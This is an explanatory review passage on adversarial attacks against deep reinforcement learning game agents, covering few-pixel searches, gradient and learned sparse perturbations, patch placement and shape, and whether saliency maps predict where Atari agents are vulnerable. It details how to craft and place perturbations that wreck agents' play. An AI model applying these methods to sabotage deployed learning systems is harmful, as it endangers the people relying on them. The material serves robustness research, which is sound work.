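Random dots might matter, because *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that small uniform random noise significantly reduced the scores of Atari agents. It suggested that agents overfit because Atari frames never contain the noise, occlusion or lighting changes found in photographs. But in Kos and Song's Pong experiments, faint random noise had almost no effect. Neither result is about isolated bright pixels, so the size of this effect in Qu and colleagues' experiments is unknown.

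### Starting from the previous frame's answer

Running the victim up to 400 times per frame is slow for a live game. An Atari agent usually decides once every four screen frames, or 67 milliseconds. To finish 400 evaluations in that time, the attacker would have to complete each one in 0.17 milliseconds, or run each generation of ten as a batch in 1.7 milliseconds.

Consecutive observations are similar, sharing three of their four frames in the standard pipeline. Qu and colleagues' attack searched each frame separately, but later attacks use this similarity for a warm start, adding the best solution from an earlier frame to the initial population for the next one. If the old pixel still changes the agent's action, the search ends almost immediately; otherwise it continues from there and can move the pixel.

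Three members of the same team introduced this kind of reuse in *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021). They compared three ways of reusing earlier solutions. One takes the solution from a preceding case, and the other two are based on random projections and principal components, which reduce an image to fewer numbers. On six games and four trained policies, reuse often cut the computation time to nearly zero.

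*Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* gives a closer view of the cost. It uses four-pixel attacks on agents trained with ACKTR, a relative of A2C, in BeamRider, Qbert and Seaquest. For each game there is one target frame and a library of 1,000 frames on which the attack has already been solved. Between 4% and 24% of the library frames have solutions that help with the target. The test counts how many generations of ten candidates each method needs before $F$ becomes positive, with a limit of 1,000 evaluations and 30 repetitions:

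| Game | Search from scratch | Simple reuse of old solutions | Best reuse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 49 to 69 | 33 to 44 | 8 to 13 |
| Qbert | 40 to 45 | 30 to 37 | 6 to 15 |
| Seaquest | 85, 86 and one failure | 43 to 57 | 5 |

The ranges cover three versions of the library with different shares of helpful frames. The search from scratch doesn't use the library, so its results within a game should differ only by chance.

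In every case, the search from scratch needed at least 40 generations, or about 400 evaluations, which is where Qu and colleagues stop. With their limit, many of these searches would have failed, even with four pixels. This doesn't contradict their scores, because the benchmark uses only one target frame per game and its own settings, but it suggests that their limit restricts the attack on some frames. Raising it might make the same attack stronger.

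The benchmark's algorithm also makes large random changes. When it alters a coordinate, the standard deviation of the change is half the frame's width or height, so the pixel often lands far from where it was. This makes the search from scratch rather like random guessing, so part of the advantage of reuse may come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

The two best reuse methods also took more computing time than simpler methods to complete 1,000 evaluations. They suit an attacker who can query the victim only a few times, but an attacker who must keep up with the game in real time may do better with the simple warm start.

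### Using gradients to choose the pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a white-box attack that Papernot and colleagues designed for classifiers, uses gradients to estimate how much each pixel would push the network towards a chosen wrong answer. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), it changes the most effective pixel, recomputes the estimates and repeats until the network gives the wrong answer or the attack reaches its maximum number of pixels. According to *PDPGD* (2021), it picks pixels in pairs. *PDPGD* also describes a version of PGD that takes a small gradient step and then cuts the perturbation back to the permitted number of pixels.

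Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, applied JSMA to a DQN that was learning their own version of Pong. The network received four stacked frames of 80 by 80 pixels and chose between moving up, moving down and standing still. They saved copies of the network during training and tested each on 100 observations drawn at random from its memory. For each observation, the attack had to make the network choose a randomly selected action other than the one it would otherwise have chosen.

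JSMA succeeded on all 100 observations at every stage of training. The success rate of FGSM, with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected a second network trained on the same experience.

This was harder than Qu and colleagues' task because the attacker had to make the agent choose a particular action, rather than whichever other action was easiest to cause. But Behzadan and Munir spread their changes over all four frames and don't report how many pixels JSMA altered. They also attacked a fairly weak agent, which won about 51% of its games after regular training. Their main experiment, in which the attacker interferes while the agent is learning, is outside the scope of masked-region attacks.

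At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the few-pixel attack of Huang and colleagues can fully change about 28 values, equivalent to changing seven pixels in all four frames. This is in the same range as the one to ten pixels that Qu and colleagues change, although Huang and colleagues can place each change in whichever frame of the stack it does the most damage. They find the values by ranking gradients once, with no search, and attack every observation.

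An attack that uses gradients needs fewer queries, but it can miss a background pixel that changes the agent's action only when the attacker turns it fully white. A genetic algorithm can find such a pixel because it tests the full change directly, but it has to run the victim agent many more times.

### Learning to make sparse changes

In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun (2022) train a second network to produce the altered observation in one pass. Their attack, advRL-GAN, is itself a reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. It compresses the clean observation into a short list of numbers, adds a learned perturbation to them and turns the result back into an image. Another network learns to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the attack to produce images that look natural.

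The training objective has two further terms. The first pushes the victim towards its least preferred action, because making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. Qu and colleagues' search has no such term. The second penalises the total absolute change to the image, which encourages the attack to leave most pixels nearly untouched but doesn't limit how many it can alter.

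The victims were A3C agents. Yu and Sun compared their attack with gradient attacks computed on a substitute agent and transferred to the victim, and with the same gradient attacks given full access. These are the average scores over ten trials, taking the most damaging of the gradient attacks in each game:

| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Best transferred attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
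| Breakout | 345.8 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 20.6 | −12.1 | 19.5 | −21 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,767 | 1,890 | 250 |

advRL-GAN has a large advantage over transferred attacks only in Pong and a modest one elsewhere, but it also changed the image less. In Pong, it changed each input value by 0.000155 on average. If the frames are the standard 84 by 84, this adds up to about 1.1 per frame, roughly the same as turning one pixel from black to white. The same calculation gives 0.7 for Breakout and 12.8 for Chopper Command.

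Those totals don't show how many pixels changed, because the same amount could be spread thinly over the whole frame. Yu and Sun call the perturbations sparse because pictures show them clustered around the ball and paddle in Breakout, the right-hand paddle in Pong and the truck the player protects in Chopper Command. They give no pixel counts, so their results can't be compared with the one-pixel scores.

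Their test of the penalty on total change gave a slightly odd result. Without the penalty, the attack altered the image more, but the victim's score rose by 34 points in Breakout and by 32 in Pong, to near its normal level. Removing a restriction can't weaken the best possible attack, so the penalty must have helped the training find a good one, perhaps by keeping the generated images close enough to the real game for the learning signal to be useful.

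### Later work

More recent attacks on agents have mostly had goals other than changing few pixels. *PGN* (2023) also trains a network to generate perturbations. It lowers a Pong agent's score from 21 to −21 and a Ms. Pac-Man agent's from 2,155 to 210, about the same as PGD with full gradients. *SEBA* (2025) mainly aims to reduce the number of interactions a black-box attacker needs. *CIVA* limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change. Still, in six frames from the survival game Crafter, its strongest changes cluster in fewer, task-relevant places than those of three other attacks. It affects the reward as much as the strongest of the three.

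Work on image classifiers has gone further in reducing the number of altered pixels. *RLGPA* describes methods that start from an image with many altered pixels, which the classifier already gets wrong, and restore the original pixels as long as the answer stays wrong. These methods need only the classifier's final answer. Applied to a game agent, they could work from the chosen action alone, without the probabilities that the attack of Qu and colleagues requires. Researchers could also use them to test whether Qu and colleagues' four-pixel attacks change more pixels than necessary.

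No independent team appears to have repeated Qu and colleagues' experiments on game scores. The 2021 follow-up comes from the same group, and the 2024 benchmark measures how quickly a search can change the agent's action on a single frame, not the effect on the return. The benchmark does confirm that changing four pixels can change an ACKTR agent's action in three games. In one of them, Seaquest, the search from scratch sometimes failed.

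## Choosing the position and shape of a patch

An attacker who changes single pixels can put each one wherever it does the most damage. A patch also has to cover the neighbouring pixels, so the attacker needs a place where the whole block works well. Let $u$ be the position of the block's top-left corner, $p$ its content and $D(u,p)$ the damage it does, measured in action flips or lost return. The attacker wants to find

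$$\max_u V(u), \qquad V(u)=\max_p D(u,p)$$

Here $V(u)$ is the damage done by the best patch content for position $u$. Computing it exactly for every position means training a new patch at each one, and an 8 by 8 patch fits into an 84 by 84 frame at 77 × 77 = 5,929 positions. Ranking the positions by a simpler score and training content only for the highest-ranked one takes less computation.

### Scoring the positions

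The most direct way to score positions is to slide a ready-made patch across the frame and count, at each position, how many recorded observations now lead the agent to a different action. This needs only black-box access, but it ranks positions only for that patch, and a patch with different content might work best elsewhere.

With white-box access, the attacker can use the flip condition and score each window by summing the absolute gradients of the margin inside it. One backward pass gives the gradient of every pixel, which is enough to score all 5,929 windows. If the patch's content will stay fixed, the attacker should average the signed gradients over many observations before taking absolute values, so that opposite signs cancel. Both versions miss places where the gradient is almost zero but a false ball would work.

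The attacker can also run whole episodes while attacking one window and measure how much return the agent loses. This accounts for when the agent makes mistakes and for the unfamiliar states that the attack leads to, which recorded observations leave out.

The methods need very different amounts of computation. The table below compares them, assuming 1,000 recorded observations, 40 rounds of training on those observations if the attacker trains the patch's content, and ten episodes per window, each 2,000 decisions long, if the attacker measures return.

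| Score | All 5,929 positions | Every fourth row and column (400 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips from one ready-made patch | 5.9 million forward passes | 400,000 forward passes |
| Flips from a patch trained at each position | 237 million forward and backward passes | 16 million forward and backward passes |
| Gradient inside the window | 1,000 forward and backward passes | The same |
| Loss of return | 59,290 episodes (119 million decisions) | 4,000 episodes (8 million decisions) |

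At the console's normal speed, 2,000 decisions take a little over two minutes. Measuring the return at every position would therefore take 91 days of play, and the coarser grid would take six days, though an emulator can run much faster. An attacker could also use gradients to shortlist windows and play episodes only for those, but this could miss good places for a false object.

### The static reward impact map

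In *Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map*, Chan, Wang and Yeung (2020) rank regions by how much return the agent loses. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) describe this procedure in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*. A feature is one input value, such as a pixel, and a window is a group of one or more features.

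1. The attacker plays episodes without an attack and averages the return.
2. The attacker picks one window and plays a whole episode, applying FGSM at every step but only to the features inside that window.
3. After repeating this $N$ times, the attacker subtracts the average return under attack from the average without it. The difference is the window's impact.
4. The attacker moves the window and repeats the measurement until every window has a value. These values form the map.
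5. Against the deployed agent, the attacker perturbs only the window with the largest impact.

The map is static because the attacker builds it once and then uses the same window at every step, but the attacker recomputes the perturbation within that window for each observation. According to Schott and colleagues, the deployed attack takes tens to hundreds of backward passes. This suggests an iterative method such as PGD, since FGSM needs only one pass, though either would fit the procedure.

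*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tests covered DQN and PPO agents in Freeway, Pong, Breakout, Fishing Derby, Space Invaders and BattleZone, with both white-box and black-box access. It lists the time needed to build the map as a limitation.

Gross and colleagues rebuilt the map of pixel impact for a DQN agent in a simplified version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their version has fewer pixels and keeps the chicken in the middle column. An episode ends when the chicken gets across or a car hits it. They sampled each pixel's impact 300 times and found the most damaging pixels on the chicken's path, as Chan and colleagues had.

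In this version, the agent earns one point for crossing and nothing otherwise, so its average return equals its probability of crossing. That let Gross and colleagues check the map with model checking, which builds a model of every state the attacked agent can reach and calculates the probability exactly, without sampling error. The most damaging pixels again lay on the chicken's path. Model checking requires the game's transition probabilities, however, and can run out of memory in larger games.

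Sampling error matters because the attacker picks the largest of many noisy values. If none of the 5,929 windows had any real effect and the attacker played ten episodes for each, the top window would still appear, by chance, to lower the agent's return by about 1.2 standard deviations. With 300 episodes per window, the figure would fall to about 0.2. Retesting the top few windows on new episodes would identify most of those that ranked high only by chance, with little extra computation.

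A window can also rank low because FGSM misses a stronger attack there. Gross and colleagues compared FGSM with the best possible attack in a taxi-driving task whose observations are a short list of variables, not an image. When FGSM attacked one variable, the probability that the taxi drove around forever with a passenger on board and never ran out of fuel was 0.19. Under the best attack on that variable, with the same limit, the probability was 0.44.

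A map may not be accurate for another agent, or even for the same agent after more training. When Gross and colleagues trained the taxi agent to resist attacks on that variable, its impact fell to 0, but the impact of every other variable rose to 1. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) similarly reports that adversarial training removes an agent's sensitivity to some features and makes it sensitive to others.

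### Why flips and return can disagree

Counting flips leaves out their timing and direction, which both matter. In Pong, the count can favour a window that changes many actions while the ball is moving away over one that changes a few just before it arrives. Flips that alternate between "up" and "down" may also cancel out, while a few in the same direction can move the paddle too far away to reach the ball.

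In *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested agents playing Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They optimised one perturbation to change the agent's action and applied it in the top-left corner of the frame at 10% of the steps. The return fell sharply when they chose the steps where the Q-values differed most between actions, but stayed close to normal when they chose the steps where the Q-values differed least. The region was the same in both tests, so ranking regions only by how often the perturbation changes the action would not show this difference.

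Return can't distinguish between windows that all reduce it to its minimum. A Pong agent can't score below −21, so every window that brings it there ranks the same, even if one needs much fainter changes than another. The attacker can separate these windows by lowering $\epsilon$ until their scores differ.

An attacker who wants a particular outcome may need to rank regions by that outcome instead. In the taxi task, changing one variable sometimes made the taxi drive endlessly, but applying FGSM to all the variables never did. The taxi has to keep making some correct decisions to avoid running out of fuel, and the broader attack probably disrupted those too.

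### What a static map misses when objects move

Freeway suits a static map because the chicken only moves up and down in one column, but in Pong and Breakout the ball crosses much of the screen. If 100 windows tile the playing area and the ball spends equal time in each, any one window contains it 1% of the time. A patch that followed the ball could do great damage even though every fixed window along the ball's path has a low impact. The map would show higher impact in places that often matter, such as the row where the Breakout paddle moves.

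*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) found that placing a patch with an object cut robot policies' task success by 24.5 to 44.5 percentage points more than placing it at the best of three fixed spots on the table.

One remedy for game agents would be to measure each window's position relative to the ball instead of the screen. The attacker would find the ball in every frame, attack a window at a chosen offset from it and record the return as before. Atari objects look much the same from frame to frame, so finding them should be easy. No published study appears to have done this for a game agent.

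### Position first, content second

In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis from Washington University in St. Louis, Tong (2023) chooses a position and then trains a patch there. Tong attacks DQN agents on Atari games and PPO agents on Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. According to the abstract, the patches performed comparably to FGSM and PGD attacks under the same bound on total perturbation. The patches may still have been much easier to see, because they concentrate the change in fewer pixels.

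A fixed position is probably harder to choose in Procgen than in Atari, because walls and enemies are in different places on each level.

Huai and colleagues had already confined a perturbation to a square region, although Tong's abstract describes patches as previously untested on deep reinforcement learning. They chose the square's position by hand and made it 40 by 40 pixels by default, which covers 23% of the 84 by 84 frames they used for DQN and 25% of the 80 by 80 frames for A3C. In one Pong example, perturbing a 20 by 20 square in the corner by at most 0.12 at each pixel changed the agent's action from "down" to "up".

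The corner is at the opponent's end of the court, so the patch didn't need to touch the agent's paddle. But Huai and colleagues did not compare positions, so the corner might be an unusually good place or a poor one. In their formula, the patch replaces the pixels in the region, although they describe adding a perturbation to them. If the attack did replace them, the 40 by 40 square may have worked partly by hiding the opponent's paddle.

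Choosing the position before training the patch works well only if the score used to choose it predicts how well the trained patch will work there. In face recognition, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) found that the best position depends on the pattern, and that a pattern made for one position tends to work well only in a small area around it. Its attack therefore chooses both together, using a reinforcement learning agent that proposes attack settings and learns from the target's responses.

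*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) attacks image classifiers by alternating between updating the patch's content and taking one step to improve its location. One version does this 50 times from each of three random starts. Alternating takes far less computation than training a patch at every position, but a search that moves in small steps can miss a better position on the other side of the image.

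Position matters less if the attacker trains the patch to work anywhere. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) tested general-purpose patches on image classifiers and found that training and attacking at random locations worked nearly as well as using the most salient location. A patch trained for one known spot on a game screen lacks that flexibility, so a poor choice of spot could weaken the attack more.

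### Evidence from photographs

The largest test of position alone comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made patches across ImageNet photographs without retraining them for each position. Their benchmark, PatchMap, uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and tests positions at every second row and column. The patches are squares 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide, which cover 5%, 1.2% and 0.2% of the image.

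PatchMap contains more than 100 million placements tested on one classifier, ResNet-50. The full design has about 19 billion combinations (50,000 photographs, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 grid positions), so PatchMap covers under 1% of it.

Kimhi and colleagues found consistent weak spots. They also recorded how many of the photographs that ResNet-50 normally classified correctly had at least one position where the patch changed the label. These are the results for two of the 50-pixel patches, named after the labels they were designed to produce:

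| Patch | Success at a random position | Photographs with at least one successful position |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | 39% | 84% |
| Guitar | 32% | 94% |

The guitar patch works better than the plate patch if the attacker can choose the position, and worse otherwise. This is further evidence that choosing position and content separately weakens the attack. With the 10-pixel patches, about 70% of photographs still had at least one position where the attack succeeded, but finding one can take thousands of queries per photograph.

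Kimhi and colleagues propose a way to place the patch without access to the classifier. A separate segmentation network estimates which pixels belong to an object, and the attacker puts the patch where it covers the most object pixels, weighted by the network's confidence. They report that this raises the success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points compared with random or fixed placement. In their detailed results for the 50-pixel plate patch, the gain over random placement is slightly smaller, averaging 6.5 points on four normally trained classifiers, and the gain over fixed placement is 13 points. On a fifth classifier, trained to resist attacks, the gains are 3 and 8 points respectively.

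On ResNet-50, the shortcut raised the plate patch's success rate from 39% to 46%, far below the 84% possible with the best position for each photograph. The most vulnerable places were mostly on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. The fixed positions, chosen as the best of four offsets from the image centre, did worse than random ones on all five classifiers. Testing a patch in a single hand-picked place can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is.

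These percentages don't apply to games. An ImageNet photograph usually has one main object, and the classifier has to name it. An Atari frame has several small objects, and the best action can depend on the distance between two of them. A patch placed to cover the most object pixels could land on a large but irrelevant object and miss the ball.

### Shape

Most of these patches are squares, which are easy to slide across an image but not necessarily the best shape. If the most damaging pixels in Freeway lie along a vertical path, a strip 2 pixels wide and 32 tall covers four times as much of the path's length as an 8 by 8 square with the same number of pixels. A wide, low rectangle might similarly suit the paddle's row in Breakout. The attacker would have to test such a strip as a whole, because the combined effect of changing its pixels isn't just the sum of their individual effects.

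Shape also affects how many of the network's features a patch can influence, and how strongly. The first layer of the common Atari network applies its 8 by 8 filters at 400 places, four pixels apart. Away from the frame's edges, an 8 by 8 square aligned with these steps overlaps nine of those places, while an aligned 2 by 32 strip overlaps 18. But one filter placement covers all 64 of the square's pixels, while none covers more than 16 of the strip's. The strip can therefore influence more features than the square, but the square can control a few of them more fully. Which works better probably depends on the agent.

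*PatchAttack* (2020) searches for shape and position together when attacking image classifiers. Its patches are plain rectangles with no pattern, and a reinforcement learning agent chooses their sizes and positions. When the goal is any wrong label, the agent's reward is

$$r=\ln(1-y)-\frac{A}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, $A$ is the area the patches cover and $\sigma$ sets how heavily the reward penalises area. The agent earns the most reward when its patches lower the classifier's confidence without covering much of the image. The same reward could work against a game agent if $y$ were the probability of its original action.

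A mask can also follow an object's outline. The attacker could then erase or recolour a car in Freeway without changing the road around it, although the mask would have to move with the car. For a ball a pixel or two across, such a mask is almost the same as a small square. Huai and colleagues' formula allows a mask of any shape, but their experiments used only squares. No published experiment on game agents appears to compare squares, strips and object outlines of equal area, or one block with two blocks of half the size.

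## Whether the regions an agent attends to are the ones where it is vulnerable

Measuring the lost return for every position of a patch can take tens of thousands of episodes, so a cheap guide to an agent's weak spots would be very useful to an attacker. The obvious candidate is a saliency map, an estimate, made from outside the network, of how much each part of the image influences the output. The standard Atari network has no attention layers, so when researchers write that such an agent "attends to" the ball, they mean that the ball is bright on a map like this. (Transformers compute attention weights of their own, and some patches against robot policies work by capturing those weights.)

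Being highlighted on a map of the agent's attention, affecting how well the agent plays, and being exploitable by an attacker are different properties of a region. The policy depends on a region if the agent plays worse when the region's content changes. An attacker can exploit the region if they can find content that does serious damage within the attack's limits. A highlighted region might affect the agent's estimate of future reward but none of its moves. An attacker might exploit a region that no map highlights, for instance by drawing a false ball in an empty corner.

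### How researchers estimate attention

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, which is also what FGSM computes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image to make the map less speckled.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides its value among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

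$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer, and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The shares add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. For Atari networks, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) counts only positive contributions above the first layer. Each contribution is a neuron's activation times its weight, so an inactive neuron gets no relevance. If a neuron responds to balls in one corner and there is no ball there, the map omits that neuron, even though an attacker could activate it by drawing a ball there.

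Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one spot of the image at a time instead. For the frame $I_t$ and a spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot\big(1-M(i,j)\big)+A(I_t,\sigma_A)\odot M(i,j)$$

$A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, with $\sigma_A=3$. $M(i,j)$ is a soft mask that fades out from the centre of the spot, following a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. The saliency of the spot is

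$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into action probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the newest frame blurred at that spot. Using the network's value estimate instead of its logits gives a second map, which shows what influences the agent's estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth row and column, so an 80 by 80 frame needs only 256 altered copies.

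The first formula has the same form as an attack that replaces the pixels in a masked region, except that the mask has soft edges and the new content is a blur. A saliency score therefore measures the effect of one particular change, which was not designed to do harm. Blurring an empty part of the background changes nothing, so the score is zero even if the network would react strongly to a false ball placed there.

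A high score can also be misleading, because it counts changes to the logits that have no effect on the action. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "up", 1.8 for "down" and 0 for "stay". If blurring one spot lowers all three by 1, the score is 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same. If blurring another spot lowers only "up" by 0.3, the score is 0.045, but "down" becomes the most probable action.

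The method also blurs only the newest frame. The agents Greydanus and colleagues studied have a recurrent layer that carries information over from earlier frames, so an agent may still be able to locate the ball roughly after a single blur. An attacker who alters the same region in every frame removes that earlier information too.

### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues tested whether agents depend on the objects their maps highlight. They used the same network design throughout and trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average.

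Each agent's attention was measured by running relevance propagation on the same 50 observations. The method first found the units in the 512-unit layer that accounted for 90% of the relevance, then traced each one back to the pixels. Adding up the relevance inside the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score gave each object's share of the agent's attention. The background didn't count towards the shares.

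Early in training, all four algorithms shifted attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. This difference can't be inferred from the game scores, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points, while DQN reached about 200.

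Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play ten episodes. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together contain a similar number of pixels. They repeated the tests after every million training steps. These were the results:

| Algorithm | Attention on bricks | Return with recoloured bricks | Return with recoloured score and wall |
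|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN | About 60% | Fell by nearly 100% | No measurable change |
| A2C and PPO | About 20% | Almost unchanged | No measurable change |

The same change to the game ruined the performance of the agents that attended heavily to the bricks and barely affected the others, which is good evidence that attention can indicate which parts of the image a policy depends on. But DQN and A2C differ in many ways besides attention, and any of these might explain the result.

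DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. In a further experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents with buffers holding 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps, three agents for each size. Attention to the bricks rose with buffer size, from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers played about as well as those with large ones and withstood the recolouring better. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer can't be the whole explanation.

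The pattern also appeared without relevance propagation. DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks on maps made with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, though the exact shares of saliency varied. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, possibly because its averaging spreads saliency from the ball and score into the area around them.

Shares are less reliable for comparing objects than for comparing agents, because an object's share partly reflects its size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a custom version of Pong, its share rose even in networks that had not yet been trained. The comparison between algorithms avoids this problem because every agent processed the same images.

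Neither test involved an attacker. Beylier and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging brick colours or for a wall pattern that would change the agent's action. A2C and PPO didn't depend on the colour of the bricks, but they might still be vulnerable to a false ball drawn among the bricks. The control also matched the number of pixels but not necessarily the size of the change, because the network receives grey levels and two colours can differ greatly in hue but little in brightness.

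Another of their experiments shows that an object can attract an agent even when it has no effect on the agent's reward. They added a second ball to the custom Pong game, and catching or missing it did not affect the score. A2C agents trained on this version kept attending to the extra ball. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it usually went for the one that counted, but sometimes for the other. A false ball might distract an ordinary Pong agent in the same way, although the agents in this experiment had seen two balls throughout training and an ordinary agent has not.

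### The hidden opponent in Pong

In Atari Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. The vertical positions of the paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, so an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that use a decision tree to choose actions from readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects. They found that the tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

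They then tested ordinary PPO agents in a version of Pong where the opponent still plays but is invisible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of DQN agents. Yet the saliency maps for both kinds of agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to attend to the right things. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) shows a single frame in which a PPO agent that normally gets the maximum score moves correctly if the opponent is visible, but moves down and misses the ball if the opponent is hidden.

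The opponent's paddle takes up well under 1% of the screen. Hiding it doesn't change the rules or the ball, so an attacker could produce the same observation by covering the paddle with a background-coloured mask that moves with it. This would be the simplest kind of masked-region attack, since it requires no gradients and no search for a pattern.

The saliency maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, and an attacker who erased the highlighted objects one by one would have found the weakness quickly. The maps also highlighted the ball, but that does not mean the agents could play by watching the ball alone. Saliency maps are more useful for finding regions to test than for explaining how the agent uses those regions.

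A map may be incomplete even as a list of candidates. Greydanus and colleagues also studied a Pong agent, trained with A3C, that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, their map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. Alternatively, the agent's memory may have made up for a blur in a single frame. Either way, if the agent used the same shortcut as those of Delfosse and colleagues, an attacker following this map would have started with the wrong paddle.

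Huai and colleagues placed a square perturbation at the opponent's end of the Pong court. If their agents also used the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, this was one of the most influential parts of the screen, and the result would not show that an attack can succeed in a region the agent ignores.

### Similar failures in other games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts like this across many games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their HackAtari collection contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most intended to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. One variation stops all the cars in Freeway, and another moves the shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice.

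They tested several kinds of agent, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every kind scored much lower on the variations than on the original games. IMPALA, which uses a larger network, still scored above the human level on average. The readable agents of Delfosse and colleagues had the smallest drop, 20%.

These results suggest that many agents depend on details a person would consider unimportant, but most of them don't come from masked-region attacks. HackAtari edits the game's memory, which can change only the picture, as when it recolours an object, or the game itself, as when it stops the cars. In one of its Pong variations, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so the agent receives an accurate picture of a different game.

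The average drop also can't show whether the affected regions were bright on a saliency map. Blüml and colleagues argue that maps can't reveal such shortcuts, because they show which parts of the image are decisive but not the reasoning that connects them to an action.

### Testing explanations based on saliency maps

Researchers have often drawn conclusions from saliency maps without testing those conclusions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had any further experimental support.

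Atrey and colleagues tested A2C agents on versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could move objects and change the score. For each test they made three kinds of saliency map, one from gradients, one from blurring and one from masking whole objects.

The Breakout test examined a well-known strategy: the agent clears a tunnel through the bricks and sends the ball behind them. The tunnel is bright on the map, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel dimmed when it moved left and brightened when it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene didn't preserve the pattern either. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so a map made from one frame may be a poor guide to the same object elsewhere on the screen.

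Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score has no effect on what the player should do, but it was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with a random number every few steps, keeping it fixed, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The irregular changes, resetting and randomising, made the agent play worse, often because it died early. Yet the score was about as bright on the map as it was without them. Across the four tests, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and it was statistically significant in only one test.

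The map therefore correctly highlighted a region that the agent used for no good reason, but an attacker couldn't have told from the map's brightness which changes would be harmful and would have had to try them. The result also shows that the rules of a game don't reliably indicate which regions are safe. Recolouring the score in Breakout harmed none of the agents that Beylier and colleagues tested, but changing the digits in Amidar harmed this agent.

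Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, there was no consistent relationship between how bright enemies were on the map and how close they were to the player. They had seemed to become brighter as they approached, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for them, but moving them closer had almost no effect on their brightness. An attacker therefore couldn't use the map to pick out the enemy that matters most at a given moment.

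### How faithful the maps are

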